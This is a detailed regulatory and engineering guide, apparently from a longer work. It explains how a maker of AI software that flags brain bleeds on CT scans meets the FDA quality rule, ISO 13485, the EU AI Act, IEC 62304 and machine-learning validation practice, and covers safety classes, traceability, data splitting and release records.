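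FDA inspectors can now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted from inspection. The FDA's question-and-answer page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) argues that this adds no burden because manufacturers already show these records to other regulators. That argument is weaker for companies that have sold only in the US. Some managers may be tempted to write blander audit reports, but experienced inspectors will find it odd if internal audits never identify a problem. The FDA does not require an ISO 13485 certificate, and companies that have one are still subject to inspection.

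Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), an approved auditing organisation carries out one audit that covers the requirements of several countries, including the US, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan. The FDA accepts the report in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a company for a specific reason, such as a cluster of complaints. The programme is voluntary in the US. The EU is not a full member, so a European notified body still does its own audit.

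### Is ISO 13485 about to change?

ISO confirmed the 2016 edition without changes after a review in 2025. The certification body TÜV NORD expects it to stay as it is until April 2030 (*ISO 13485:2016 reconfirmed*, 2026).

ISO's management board wanted ISO 13485 to adopt the structure that other management standards share, and shortened the standard's review cycle from five years to three, according to RAPS's *Insights on upcoming revisions to ISO 13485*. The regulators behind MDSAP objected, and the chair of their council warned of "instability" in the industry, Citeline's *An Unnecessary Editorial Revision* reported. The new US rule gives them another reason to object, because it specifically incorporates the 2016 edition. If ISO published a new edition, companies would still have to follow the 2016 edition in the US until the FDA changed its regulation.

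### Management standards for AI

Two newer standards cover quality or risk in organisations that work with AI, and software suppliers' sales teams sometimes present them as alternatives to ISO 13485.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires an AI policy and assessments of AI risks and of how a system may affect individuals and society. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality and origin. In applying the standard, the company making the bleed software might ask whether the model works less well for some groups of patients, or what happens to patients whose scans move down the list. However, the standard has no requirements for design transfer, a file on each medical device or reporting incidents to device regulators, and certification to it creates no presumption of conformity with the MDR.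 The standard also uses the common ISO structure, which ISO 13485 has not adopted, so a company that runs both has to match up the clauses itself.

The other standard supports the EU AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, AI in a medical device that a notified body has to assess is generally a high-risk AI system, and Article 17 requires its provider to have a quality management system. The European standard for that system circulated as a draft, prEN 18286, in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

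Article 17 of the AI Act changes less for a company that already follows ISO 13485, because the two overlap on design control, testing, record-keeping and responsibilities. Article 17 mainly adds procedures for managing data, from collection and labelling to storage and deletion, and for monitoring and reporting under the Act. EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with the MDR, and it is not specific to any sector, so it cannot replace ISO 13485. Companies also have some time to prepare, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

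Article 17 of the EU AI Act lets companies that already need a quality system under other EU laws build the AI requirements into it. The maker of the bleed software should do that, because with two separate systems it would have to log the same missed bleed twice.

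## Developing the software to IEC 62304

ISO 13485 requires the maker of the bleed software to plan, verify and validate its design, but it contains almost nothing specific to code, which IEC 62304 covers. The current version (IEC, 2015) combines the 2006 first edition with an amendment. It lists the tasks involved in developing and maintaining medical device software and the records each should produce, but the company chooses its own programming language, tools and methods. It does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device is entirely software, so a company could follow every clause and still not know whether its product helps a radiologist.

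The trained model is a software item (an identifiable part of the software) like the other three parts of the product. Assessors also look at how the company trained it. The questionnaire for AI devices from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, covers software development separately from model training and evaluation (Team-NB, 2024).

### The software safety class

The amount of work IEC 62304 requires depends on the software safety class, which reflects how badly a software failure could hurt someone. The company has to assume that the software will fail, however good its tests are. If no failure could contribute to a hazardous situation (circumstances that expose someone to harm), the software is class A. Otherwise the company considers measures outside the software, such as a hardware interlock, a separate computer system or a hospital procedure. If these make the risk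 acceptable, the software is still class A. If they do not, the software is class B when the worst harm that could still occur is a non-serious injury, and class C when it is a serious injury or death. Until the company has assigned a class, the tasks for class C apply.

The assumption that software will certainly fail confuses many manufacturers. The Johner Institute points out that it serves only to determine the safety class, so manufacturers don't have to enter a failure probability of 100% in every row of the risk analysis.

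Outdated class definitions also cause trouble. One page from LDRA, which makes software testing tools, still uses the 2006 definition of class A as software that cannot injure anyone. Since the 2015 amendment, class A software may contribute to an injury if the risk is acceptable. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* explains that before the amendment, a company could lower the class only with hardware measures. In Jama Software's webinar *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, a consultant who has worked on the standard since 2013, explains that the drafters wanted to keep manufacturers from always ending up in class C. He thinks it is debatable whether this worked.

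If a hospital's radiologists read only the scans that the bleed-detection software flagged, any bleed the software missed would go undiagnosed. The patient could die, so the software would be class C.

The intended purpose rules this out, since radiologists read every scan. The company may count their reading as a risk control measure outside the software. If the software misses a bleed, the scan then waits only as long as it would have without the product, which the company can argue is acceptable. A worse failure would be for the software to miss a bleed and also wrongly flag thirty other scans. Those scans would move ahead of the missed one, and a radiologist might then read it two hours late. That reading would come too late to prevent the harm, so relying on the radiologist alone leaves the software in class C. If the hospital's own worklist system also raised an alarm whenever an emergency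 scan had waited too long, the worst remaining harm might be a non-serious injury, and class B would be defensible. An assessor would ask how the company knows that every hospital has switched the alarm on.

The company can classify some of its code below class C. When it divides the software into items, each item inherits the class of the whole unless the company justifies a lower one in writing and explains how it keeps the items apart. In the bleed software, the company could allow only the list reordering to write to the hospital's worklist. That item would accept only a scan number and a yes or no from the model, and would never let flagged scans delay another scan by more than ten minutes, whatever the model sent. The reordering is then class C, because patients depend on that limit, while the import, the model and the display can drop to class B. The items can run on the same computer,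 but the company has to show that a crash or a memory error in one cannot disturb another.

So the trained model, the part that worries people most, ends up in a lower safety class than a few hundred lines of queue-handling code. The class determines how much software engineering the company must do and document, not how accurate the model has to be.

The table lists the main tasks for each class. SOUP, explained later in this section, is ready-made software from outside the company.

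| Class | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Write a development plan; write and check the requirements; write the code; test the whole system against its requirements; record known defects and archive each release; list all SOUP; control changes; investigate problems; maintain the product |
| Added for B and C | Put risk measures into the requirements; describe the architecture; state what each SOUP item must do and check its published defects; divide the software into units and verify them; test how the items work together; analyse how the software could contribute to harm; judge the known defects; record how the company built the release |
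| Added for C only | Name development standards, methods and tools in the plan; identify the separation between items that risk control needs, and how to ensure it works; write and check a detailed design for every unit and interface; check units for problems such as memory errors, poor fault handling and wrong behaviour at boundary values |

### From the plan to the released version

An assessor usually tests a development file by tracing one requirement through it. For the bleed software, a good choice is the requirement that the import refuse incomplete scans, since a bleed may lie in the missing slices.

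The development plan states who does which tasks, what documents they produce, and how the company will link requirements, tests and risk measures. The company must keep the plan up to date. The assessor compares it with what the company did. For example, if the plan requires a review of every code change, the assessor picks a change and asks to see its review.

Each software requirement needs a number, a source and wording that permits a test, and it must not contradict the others. "The import handles incomplete scans safely" is too vague to test. A testable version is "The import rejects a scan if the gap between two neighbouring slices is larger than the scanner's setting, and shows a warning on the worklist within ten seconds." The Johner Institute finds the standard's list of requirement types muddled because it includes design decisions such as database definitions. It also reports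 that even some large corporations keep two versions of the requirements document, one for auditors and one for developers. Programmers build from the second, so an assessor has good reason to ask them which version they use.

**Architecture.** The architecture describes the software items, their interfaces and any software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The assessor looks for the item that implements the requirement, in this case the import, and checks that a rejected scan cannot reach the model by another path.

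**Detailed design.** A unit is a piece of software that the company does not divide further. For class C items, the company describes each unit and its interfaces in enough detail for a programmer to build it correctly. The ten-minute limit in the list reordering needs this description, but the slice check does not, because it is in a class B item.

During unit implementation and verification, the programmers write the code and check each unit against criteria they set in advance, by testing, review or automatic analysis. For example, a tester might run the slice check on a complete scan, a scan without its tenth slice and a scan without its last five. The third scan passes because removing slices from the end leaves no gap. The code meets the requirement, but the requirement is wrong because it should also compare the number of slices received with the number the scanner recorded. If nobody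 had thought of the third case, every link from requirement to test would have been complete and the product would still have been unsafe, which illustrates Leveson's complaint about such standards.

During integration, the team combines the software items according to the plan and tests the connections between them. It also repeats earlier tests to check that new code has not broken existing functions. The assessor looks for a test in which the import refuses a scan and the display shows the warning.

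In system testing, the team tests the complete software against every software requirement. For each test, the team records the software version, test equipment, tester, date and result. Class A software did not need system testing before 2015.

At release, the company lists the remaining known defects, records the version, archives it and makes sure that hospitals receive an undamaged copy. For classes B and C, it also explains why the known defects are acceptable and documents how it built the release.

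The links usually end up in a traceability table. Two rows of it might look like this:

| Risk measure | Requirement | Item | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete scans must not reach the model | R-41: reject scans with gaps or too few slices; warn | Image import, class B | Unit 112, integration 20, system 41 | Passed in version 1.0.3 |
| False flags must not delay other patients for long | R-57: flagged scans delay no other scan by more than ten minutes | List reordering, class C | Unit 140, integration 31, system 57 | Failed in 1.0.2 (problem report 88); passed in 1.0.3 |

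An assessor reads the table in both directions. A requirement without a test is an obvious gap, but a test or function without a requirement may be worse, because someone has added behaviour that nobody analysed for risk. The failed test in the second row does not harm the file, since an assessor would have more questions about a file with no failures at all.

### The processes that continue after release

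The other four processes run alongside development and go on for as long as hospitals use the product.

**Software risk management** produces a list of the ways each class B or C software item could contribute to harm, including through wrong requirements and faults in software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Each entry has a risk control measure and a test. The list feeds into the wider risk analysis under ISO 14971. The assessor checks that each measure also appears as a requirement.

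**Configuration management** records exactly which versions of the code, SOUP and documents make up each release. Nobody may change a controlled item without an approved request. An assessor might ask the company to show what went into version 1.0.3 and who approved a particular change from 1.0.2.

**Problem resolution** requires the company to write a report on each problem, giving its cause, its effect on safety and the decision to fix it or leave it. The company must also look for trends across these reports and tell users or authorities about problems where necessary.

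The maintenance process requires a plan for collecting feedback and deciding which of it points to a problem. It also covers assessing how a change affects the released product, repeating the necessary development tasks and releasing the new version. According to the Johner Institute, many manufacturers do not understand why both maintenance and problem resolution impose requirements on problem reports. Roughly, problem resolution is for finding out what went wrong, while maintenance is for deciding what happens to the released product. An assessor can check both by tracing one complaint to the problem report, the approved change, the repeated tests and the release that contained the fix.

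### Ready-made and older software

SOUP, "software of unknown provenance", is generally available software that was not written for a medical device, or older code without adequate development records. In the bleed software, it includes the operating system, the library that reads CT images and the library that runs the model. The developers of these components are not expected to have followed IEC 62304, so the manufacturer has to assess whether each one is good enough for this product.

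For every SOUP item, the company records the name, the maker and the exact version. For classes B and C it also states what the item must do, such as "reads compressed CT images without changing any pixel value", and which hardware and software it needs. It then reads the published list of defects for that version and decides whether any could contribute to harm. For a CT product, an open report that the image library sometimes sorts slices in the wrong order would matter, while a fault in its ultrasound support would not. The maintenance plan must cover how the company will handle updates and what it will do when the maker drops support.

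The list is usually much longer than the team expects, because one Python library may bring in dozens of others, all of which are part of the product. The FDA's cybersecurity rules lead to a similar list, the software bill of materials, but it serves mainly to find known vulnerabilities and does not replace the requirements or the assessment of defects.

The 2015 amendment has a separate clause for legacy software, which is software already legally on the market whose maker cannot show that it followed the current standard. The maker may review the product's record in use, analyse its risks, compare its documents with the standard and close only those gaps where doing so would reduce risk. The maker needs at least system test records. Kaestner says in the Jama Software webinar that some companies have used the clause "to cheat". The bleed software does not qualify as legacy software because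 it was a prototype that a hospital tried out in a research project and was never on the market.

### Working in short cycles

IEC 62304 does not require its processes to be completed in sequence, although the list looks like one and many device companies for years finished all requirements before anyone wrote code. AAMI TIR45, a report from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, explains how to combine the standard with agile development, in which a team delivers small improvements every few weeks. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes that the FDA recognises the 2023 version of TIR45.

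In each cycle the team picks a few requirements, updates the risk analysis and architecture where necessary, writes the code and tests, and adds the links to the traceability table. A feature is finished only when its records are complete. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) gives the example of PathAI's AISight, whose public 510(k) summary describes development in such cycles with a design review in each. The usual mistake is to postpone the documents to a "documentation sprint" before submission. By then the team has forgotten why it rejected a design and has to reconstruct the records.

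### What the FDA wants to see

The FDA has its own scale for software, which determines only how much of the file the company submits. The agency's 2023 guidance on software submissions replaced three "levels of concern" with two documentation levels. Enhanced documentation applies if a failure could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Basic documentation applies to everything else.

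At both documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, the FDA expects a software description, the risk management file, requirements, architecture, system test results, a version history and a list of unresolved defects. The Enhanced level adds the detailed design specification, unit and integration test plans and reports, and the full configuration management and maintenance plans. A declaration of conformity to IEC 62304 can replace the description of the company's development and maintenance practices, but not the test results.

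The safety classes in IEC 62304 do not match the FDA's documentation levels. The FDA assesses risk before any control measures, whereas IEC 62304 first takes external measures into account, so a class A product can still need Enhanced documentation. Kaestner and Furlong, in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, confirm that the drafters do not intend to align the standard with the FDA's guidance.

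For the bleed software, a company could argue for Basic documentation because radiologists read every scan as usual, which is part of the intended use and not an added safeguard. Enhanced documentation is the safer assumption, because a long delay can kill a patient with a bleed. It also adds little work for the list reordering, since class C already requires the additional documents. For the class B items, the company would have to write design specifications that IEC 62304 does not require.

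### Security during development

IEC 62304 covers little about protecting software from attackers. IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021, adds security tasks for the same kinds of process. According to ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security*, IEC 81001-5-1 adapts IEC 62443-4-1, a standard for industrial control systems, to health software.

During planning and design, the company works out who might attack the product and how. For the bleed software, someone on the hospital network could send the reordering item a forged message that puts a scan at the top of the list, or flood it with thousands of messages until real alerts no longer get through. The company writes the countermeasures as requirements and tests them like any others. It also sets rules for secure coding, tries to break into its own product, and sets up ways for outsiders to report weaknesses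 and for hospitals to get updates quickly.

Some of this work falls to the hospital, which has to configure its network and install the updates. The standard is getting an official clarification because it has been unclear what the manufacturer must tell the hospital about these duties. DIN's *Interpretation Sheet 1* lists the clarification as a project begun in October 2025. ISO also lists a second edition, which is now being drafted. Assessors will want the file to show one risk process that covers both accidents and attacks, because a forged message and a programming error can put a patient in the same danger.

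### Code written by AI tools

AI coding assistants write an estimated 40% or more of new code in large companies, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. It warns that such code makes it harder to show how a product came to do what it does. IEC 62304 does not mention these tools, and its requirements apply to the code whoever or whatever wrote it. Code that an assistant writes for the bleed software is also not SOUP in the ordinary sense, since it did not exist beforehand and nobody else distributes it. It is the company's own code, so the company must carry out all the tasks the standard requires for the software's safety class.

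Most of the public advice comes from consultancies and developers, and none of it binds an assessor. ISO 13485 requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality system. The Johner Institute argues that a tool for writing product code needs no such validation if the usual reviews, code analysis and tests follow, because these catch a machine's errors as well as a person's, but it makes an exception for critical algorithms. It considers test code a borderline case and says a tool that writes test plans should be validated, since hardly anything later in the process reveals a missing test.

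The institute also warns that developers who are used to good code from an assistant stop checking it carefully, and recommends that companies demand concrete results from each review. It expects auditors to raise the subject at their next visit. Auditors have some reason to do so, because notified bodies have already received clinical evaluations that cite literature invented by language models.

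Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, goes further and argues that a company can get a prototype cleared without rewriting it, even if clinicians produced it by describing what they want to an AI tool. The company treats the prototype as a black box, writes down what it must do, adds checks on its inputs and outputs, replaces insecure libraries and tests the whole. On this view, compliance depends on the evidence rather than the code. The argument is right up to a point, but the approach is insufficient for a class C item because IEC 62304 also requires a detailed design and verification of each unit within the prototype. A company could try to classify the prototype as SOUP because it lacks development records, but an assessor would have good reason to object to a company declaring its own new code to be of unknown origin.

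StarFish Medical, which develops devices for other companies, wants a trained developer to review everything that an AI tool produces. IEC 62304 does not require this. It lets a company choose how to verify its units, and automated tests can be enough. The risk of missing an error is greatest when the same AI assistant writes both the code and the tests. If it treats "incomplete scan" as meaning only a scan with gaps, both the code and the tests will check only for gaps, and a scan missing its last five slices will pass. *Reducing Barriers to Test Automation Through AI-Assisted Development* makes a reasonable case for using AI tools to automate the tests that device makers must repeat for every release. But somebody who has not seen the code should derive the test cases from the requirement and the risk analysis.

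### The second edition

The IEC has been trying to replace the 2006 edition for years. It circulated a draft for a vote in February 2018, but the IEC (2021) recorded on the next draft that this one had not received the approval it needed. According to a note reproduced in *Health software*, a page by the standards seller iTeh, IEC members had approved that draft but ISO and CENELEC had not. The next draft also failed, and its status changed to "withdrawn" around the start of 2022. Only a design specification of two or three pages survived. Kaestner says that not every national committee likes it, but the project team stays close to it to avoid another failure.

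Several companies announced the new edition for 2026. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave the date as 12 August, and Health Tech World's *AI as a medical device* repeated it, but no new edition appeared that month. Critical Software later moved its forecast to 2027 and said the text was stable. The official record does not support the claim of stability. The latest completed step in the IEC project entry, as displayed by Serbia's standards institute, is the approval of a working draft for registration as a committee draft, in April 2025. The next entry is a committee draft dated 29 May 2026. A draft for voting and a final draft have to follow before publication.

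In July the second committee draft had not yet appeared, and the Johner Institute expected no final draft before 2028, so the IEC's forecast of October 2028 looks early. Much of the delay comes from the nearly 1,500 comments on the first committee draft. Kaestner and Furlong estimate that if three people spend five minutes on each comment, the discussion alone takes about 47 working days of their combined time.

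The draft replaces the three classes with two levels of "process rigour". Level I corresponds roughly to class A, and Level II to classes B and C together. Software would qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm is negligible, though this wording may change. Measures outside the software would still count toward this classification. The draft also separates defects from failures: a company must assume that its software contains defects, but it may argue that these will rarely cause a failure. This should settle the confusion about the 100% rule. People will probably argue instead about what "very unlikely" means, and the drafters are putting much of their effort into an annex on that question.

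The two levels, which the drafters present as a simplification, would remove the benefit of separating items in the bleed software, because the import, the model and the display would move from class B to Level II, alongside the list reordering. Some members of the German committee are discussing whether companies could use the development plan to restore the distinction between B and C within Level II. Requirements would rise at both levels. All software would need an architecture and documented verification methods, and Level II software would also need static code review (checking code without running it).

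The draft would widen the scope from medical device software to all health software, including hospital record systems and wellness apps. Because many makers of such software are outside device law, the draft no longer makes ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 mandatory references. The Johner Institute, commenting on an earlier draft, doubted that notified bodies would accept other risk management methods from device makers. They probably would not, and a company selling in Europe still needs ISO 14971 or something equally good. The institute also criticised the draft for separating security risks from other risks, which might lead companies to set up two systems, and for requiring a "detailed design" of units that by definition have no further parts. Such old problems survive because the drafters are cautious about reopening a text on which they have already failed to agree once.

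The drafters have also scaled back the requirements for AI. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) described planning requirements that included a development life cycle for AI. By July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the working draft had moved this material to an annex that adds no obligations. Kaestner calls the small role of AI deliberate, because IEC 62304 is a process standard and separate AI standards are under development. The draft scope that BSI posted for comment explicitly excludes data quality and the validation of behaviour that emerges from training, the two matters on which a company developing the bleed software most needs guidance.

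Until the new edition appears, a company can declare conformity only to the 2015 version, and Kaestner expects a transition period of perhaps three years afterwards. The first release of the bleed software will therefore almost certainly be reviewed under classes A, B and C. The company can prepare for the new edition with little effort by writing down its verification methods and describing the architecture of its class A software too, since later releases may need both.

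## Fitting a trained model into the software lifecycle

IEC 62304 assumes that people decide what a piece of software should do, write a design, turn the design into code and check the code against the design. The list reordering in the bleed software fits this pattern because a reviewer can read the ten-minute limit, read the code and see whether they agree. The trained model does not fit. Its code is short and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add numbers. It flags one scan and not another because of several million parameters, which a training program adjusted step by step until the model's answers on past scans came close to the labels. Nobody wrote those parameters, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them how the model detects bleeding.

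The draft second edition leaves this gap open, so manufacturers have to decide for themselves which part of the machine-learning work counts as the software they design and verify.

### Is the software the model or the training pipeline?

A company can treat the model as another software unit and verify it by measuring its performance. If the requirement is to flag at least 92% of scans with bleeding and the model flags 94% of them in the test, the unit passes. Alternatively, the company can treat the training pipeline, meaning the programs that select the scans, prepare them and fit the parameters, as the software it develops. The parameter file is then an output of the pipeline, much as a compiled program is the output of source code.

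| | Model as a software unit | Pipeline as the developed software |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design | Covers layers, inputs and outputs; the same text would fit a useless model | Covers every step from raw scan to parameter file |
| Unit verification | Measures what the hospital receives, but only as a rate over a sample | Gives a clear pass or fail for each program, but a correct pipeline can produce a poor model |
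| Traceability | Runs from a requirement to a test result, with nothing inside the model to link to | Runs from the parameter file back to data, code and settings, but not to a clinical need |

As a class B item, the model needs no detailed design under IEC 62304, but the company has to write one anyway if an assessor puts the model in class C or the FDA expects Enhanced documentation. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on the whole life of such products, recommends a description detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model", which is a useful test for the detailed design. The design therefore has to cover the data and the training, because a list of layers would not be enough to reproduce the model.

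Unit verification is harder because a model can pass with six misses in a hundred, whereas one wrong answer fails the slice check. The score does not show what those six patients have in common, and two models trained from different random starting points can both reach 94% and miss different people. The pipeline's programs can still be tested in the ordinary way, for example by checking that the splitting program never puts one patient in both the training data and the test set. But the pipeline differs from a compiler, which is supposed to preserve the meaning of the source code, because training gives no such assurance. Even if every program in the pipeline is free of errors, the model may still fail on patients with metal clips because the data contained none.

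The pipeline also never reaches a hospital, so a company that verified only the pipeline would have verified something it does not sell.

The sensible course is to list the model in the architecture as a software item with measured requirements and to use the pipeline documents as its detailed design. A requirement on small bleeds, for example, can then be traced to the number of small bleeds in the training data, the page of the labelling instructions that defines them, and the test result for small bleeds alone. Team-NB's questionnaire, which has separate parts for software development and model training, suits a file organised this way.

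*Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a lifecycle for machine learning models that inspect class III devices in the factory. It covers only locked models, which do not change in use. It draws on ISO 13485 and GAMP 5, an industry guide to computerised systems in pharmaceutical manufacturing, rather than on IEC 62304. Its most practical idea is a specification sheet for each dataset, listing the version, the storage location, the number of examples in each class, the imaging set-up, the instructions to labellers and the known sources of bias. A maker of head CT software could use that sheet almost unchanged.

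One hospital applied a quality system meant for physical devices to a prediction model in its electronic records. *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software* reports that 83% of the system's elements were applicable to software. An outside auditor thought the technical file was a good basis but questioned the validation of the software and its results, partly because the developers had not used IEC 62304. The auditor acknowledged that there were still very few harmonised standards under the MDR. The general quality system met most of the hospital's needs but left doubts about validation, which matters most for a model.

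### What regulators ask for

The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, issued joint principles for good machine learning practice, which *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* summarises as representative data, validation by several disciplines and clear interfaces for the people in charge. The IMDRF, the international regulators' forum, published its own version in 2025. Its ten principles come down to this:

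1. Understand the intended purpose, and involve several disciplines throughout the product's life.
2. Follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
3. Evaluate the product on data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data independent of test data.
5. Choose reference standards (the "correct answers") that suit the purpose.
6. Choose a model that suits the data and the intended purpose.
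7. Assess how people and the software perform together.
8. Test under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear, essential information.
10. Monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

These are hard to disagree with and nearly as hard to fail, because they contain no numbers or methods. The FDA's draft guidance is more useful to a development team because it lists what a submission should contain. The agency bases its recommendations on its experience of reviewing AI devices, so a company can expect similar questions even though the guidance is not binding. The document has been a draft since 7 January 2025. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the FDA put finalising it among its top priorities for the next twelve months.

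### Requirements as numbers

The company writes the model's requirements before the training runs that are meant to produce the product. For the bleed software they might read:

- R-61: On head CT scans of adults, from hospitals that supplied no training data, the model flags at least 92% of scans with bleeding.
- R-62: It flags at most 5% of scans without bleeding.
- R-63: It flags at least 85% of scans on which the bleed is smaller than 5 millilitres.
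- R-64: If it cannot assess a scan, it returns an error and never "no suspected bleed".

The figure in R-62 is based on how false alarms affect the worklist. Suppose a hospital takes 200 head CT scans a day and 20 of them show a bleed. A model that just meets R-61 finds about 18 of the 20. If it also flags 5% of the other 180 scans, nine false alarms move up the list each day. At 10% there would be 18, so half of all alerts would be wrong. Radiologists would soon stop trusting the flag, and the reordering would be harder to keep within its ten-minute limit.

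Overall accuracy would be a poor requirement here because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of these scans. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* links the choice of performance measure to the clinical impact of errors and to the risk analysis under ISO 14971. This product therefore needs separate limits for missed bleeds and false alarms, since they harm different patients. R-63 is included because good average performance can hide poor performance in a subgroup, a danger the FDA also points out.

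The model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Lowering the threshold finds more bleeds but raises more false alarms, so moving it to help meet R-61 makes R-62 harder to meet, and vice versa. The company chooses the threshold on data set aside for tuning, and the FDA expects it to explain how. The final test needs enough scans to show that the limits hold.

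### Choosing the scans

The rules for including scans should follow from the intended purpose, which covers head CT without contrast agent in adults, on the scanner types named in the instructions. If the team adds an exclusion, such as leaving out patients with metal clips because their scans are hard to read, the instructions must exclude those patients too, or the software must reject their scans on import.

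The FDA recommends documenting which hospitals supplied the data, when the scans were taken, the size and limitations of each dataset, and the checks against human error. It allows teams to remove incorrect, duplicate or incomplete scans from the training data, but recommends processing test data only as the product will process real scans. Removing blurred scans from the test set therefore inflates the score unless the product also rejects them on import.

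Models also pick up patterns unrelated to disease. The FDA gives the example of skin images in which a ruler appears next to the melanomas. A head CT dataset would have the same problem if all its bleeds came from a trauma centre and all its normal scans came from an outpatient clinic with a different scanner, because a model could score very well by recognising the scanner. Each site should therefore supply scans both with and without bleeding, and counting the scans of each kind by site shows whether it did.

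The FDA notes that AI devices may be more sensitive than other devices to peculiarities in their data, and may need a higher proportion of US cases in clinical validation. A company that has trained and tested its model on German and Spanish scans will probably have to find American hospitals to supply cases before it applies to the FDA.

The team also needs the right to use the scans. The bleed software began as a research prototype, and a hospital's permission for a research project does not automatically cover a commercial product. Some public image collections allow research use only. The agreement with each hospital should permit commercial use, let the company keep the scans while the product is on sale, and let reviewers see them. It should also specify what happens if the hospital withdraws its scans, because the company could no longer repeat the training run behind the released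 model.

### Labels and disagreement between readers

The reference standard is the best available evidence of whether a scan shows a bleed. For head CT it usually comes from experienced radiologists, and they disagree. The FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw, how much they differed, and how the company settled the differences. It also asks whether each clinician worked without knowing the others' decisions, and recommends that they do.

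In the bleed project, two neuroradiologists could read every test scan separately, without seeing the model's output, and a third could decide the cases on which they differ. Suppose they read 1,000 scans, each of them marks 100 as bleeding, and they differ on 60. They agree on 94% of the scans, which sounds excellent. But two readers who each marked 10% of scans at random would agree on 82%, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

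κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

The raw numbers are even plainer. At least one reader saw a bleed on 130 scans, and both saw it on only 70.

The 60 disputed scans stay in the test set, labeled by the third reader's decision. They are mostly small and faint bleeds, so dropping them as unreliable would make the test easier exactly where the product is weakest. The company should also report the model's results on these scans separately, since missing a bleed that two specialists disagreed about is different from missing an obvious one.

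Training data can use cheaper labels, such as those taken from the original radiology reports, because a model can tolerate some random errors. It is less able to tolerate systematic errors, such as those from reports that seldom mention old bleeds.

### Splitting the data, and how leakage shows

The team divides its scans into a training set, a tuning set (for choosing between models and setting the threshold) and a test set. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model or its developers, and it makes the measured performance better than the true performance.

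Training and test data have to be split by patient, not by scan. Someone with a brain bleed often has three or four scans within a week. If Monday's scan is in the training data and Tuesday's is in the test set, the model is tested on a skull and a bleed it was trained on. Hospitals also differ in their scanners and practices, so the FDA recommends that test data generally come from sites that played no part in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

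Patient numbers alone will not catch every overlap. A hospital that exports its archive twice may give the same anonymous patient two different codes. The team can compare checksums, short codes computed from each file that change whenever the file does, and then search for near-identical images. Other signs come from the results:

- The model does far better on the company's test set than at the first new hospital.
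- It agrees with the reference standard more closely than the expert readers agree with each other.
- It still beats chance after the team blanks out the brain and leaves only the edges of the picture.

Even when the training and test sets share no patients, choosing a model by its test score leaks information from the test set. Suppose the team has trained 200 models, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and measures each on the same 300 bleeds. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), about 1.7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 200 scores would typically be about 2.7 standard errors above the truth, at nearly 95%. Real models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the best score is still biased upward. This is why the FDA wants controls that keep the test set away from the developers. In a small company,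 one person outside the development team can hold the test scans, run the frozen model on them and log every use.

### Repeatable training and one configuration

For ordinary code, developers can use the build record that IEC 62304 requires for classes B and C to build the same program again. But two training runs with the same data, code and settings can end with different parameters. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order of the numbers, and graphics processors may add them in a different order each time. The resulting differences grow over millions of training steps.

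A team can force training to run in a fixed order, which usually slows it down. It can also accept the variation, archive the parameter file itself and show that repeated runs give "equivalent" models, to use the FDA's term. One useful check is to repeat the run five times with different random starting points. If the sensitivities fall between 93% and 95%, the process is stable. If one run gives 86%, the released model's performance is partly due to luck, and the team can't promise that the next model will match it.

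Configuration management then has to tie all the pieces together, because a version number for the code alone says little about a model. A release record for the bleed software might contain:

| Item | Entry for release 1.0.3 |
|---|---|
| Training and tuning scans | Dataset 7, a list of 38,400 scans with a checksum for each |
| Labels | Version 7.2, made under version 4 of the labelling instructions |
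| Training code and settings | Run 187, with code version, random starting point and all settings |
| Libraries and hardware for training | Exact versions; type of graphics processor |
| Parameter file | Checksum of the file from run 187 |
| Threshold | 0.42 |
| Preparation of the images | Version of the program that resizes slices and adjusts brightness |
| Converted model | Checksum, and the version of the conversion program |

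Teams tend to forget the entry for the threshold, which is a single number in a settings file. Changing it from 0.42 to 0.38 affects which patients the software flags, even though the parameters and the code stay the same.

### Machine-learning frameworks as SOUP

The SOUP list includes the graphics processor driver as well as the ready-made libraries. The requirement for the library that runs the model could be "gives the same score as the reference version to within 0.001 on the 500 comparison scans". Public defect lists for machine-learning libraries can have thousands of entries, so the team can list the operations its model uses, perhaps twenty, and read only the defects that concern them.

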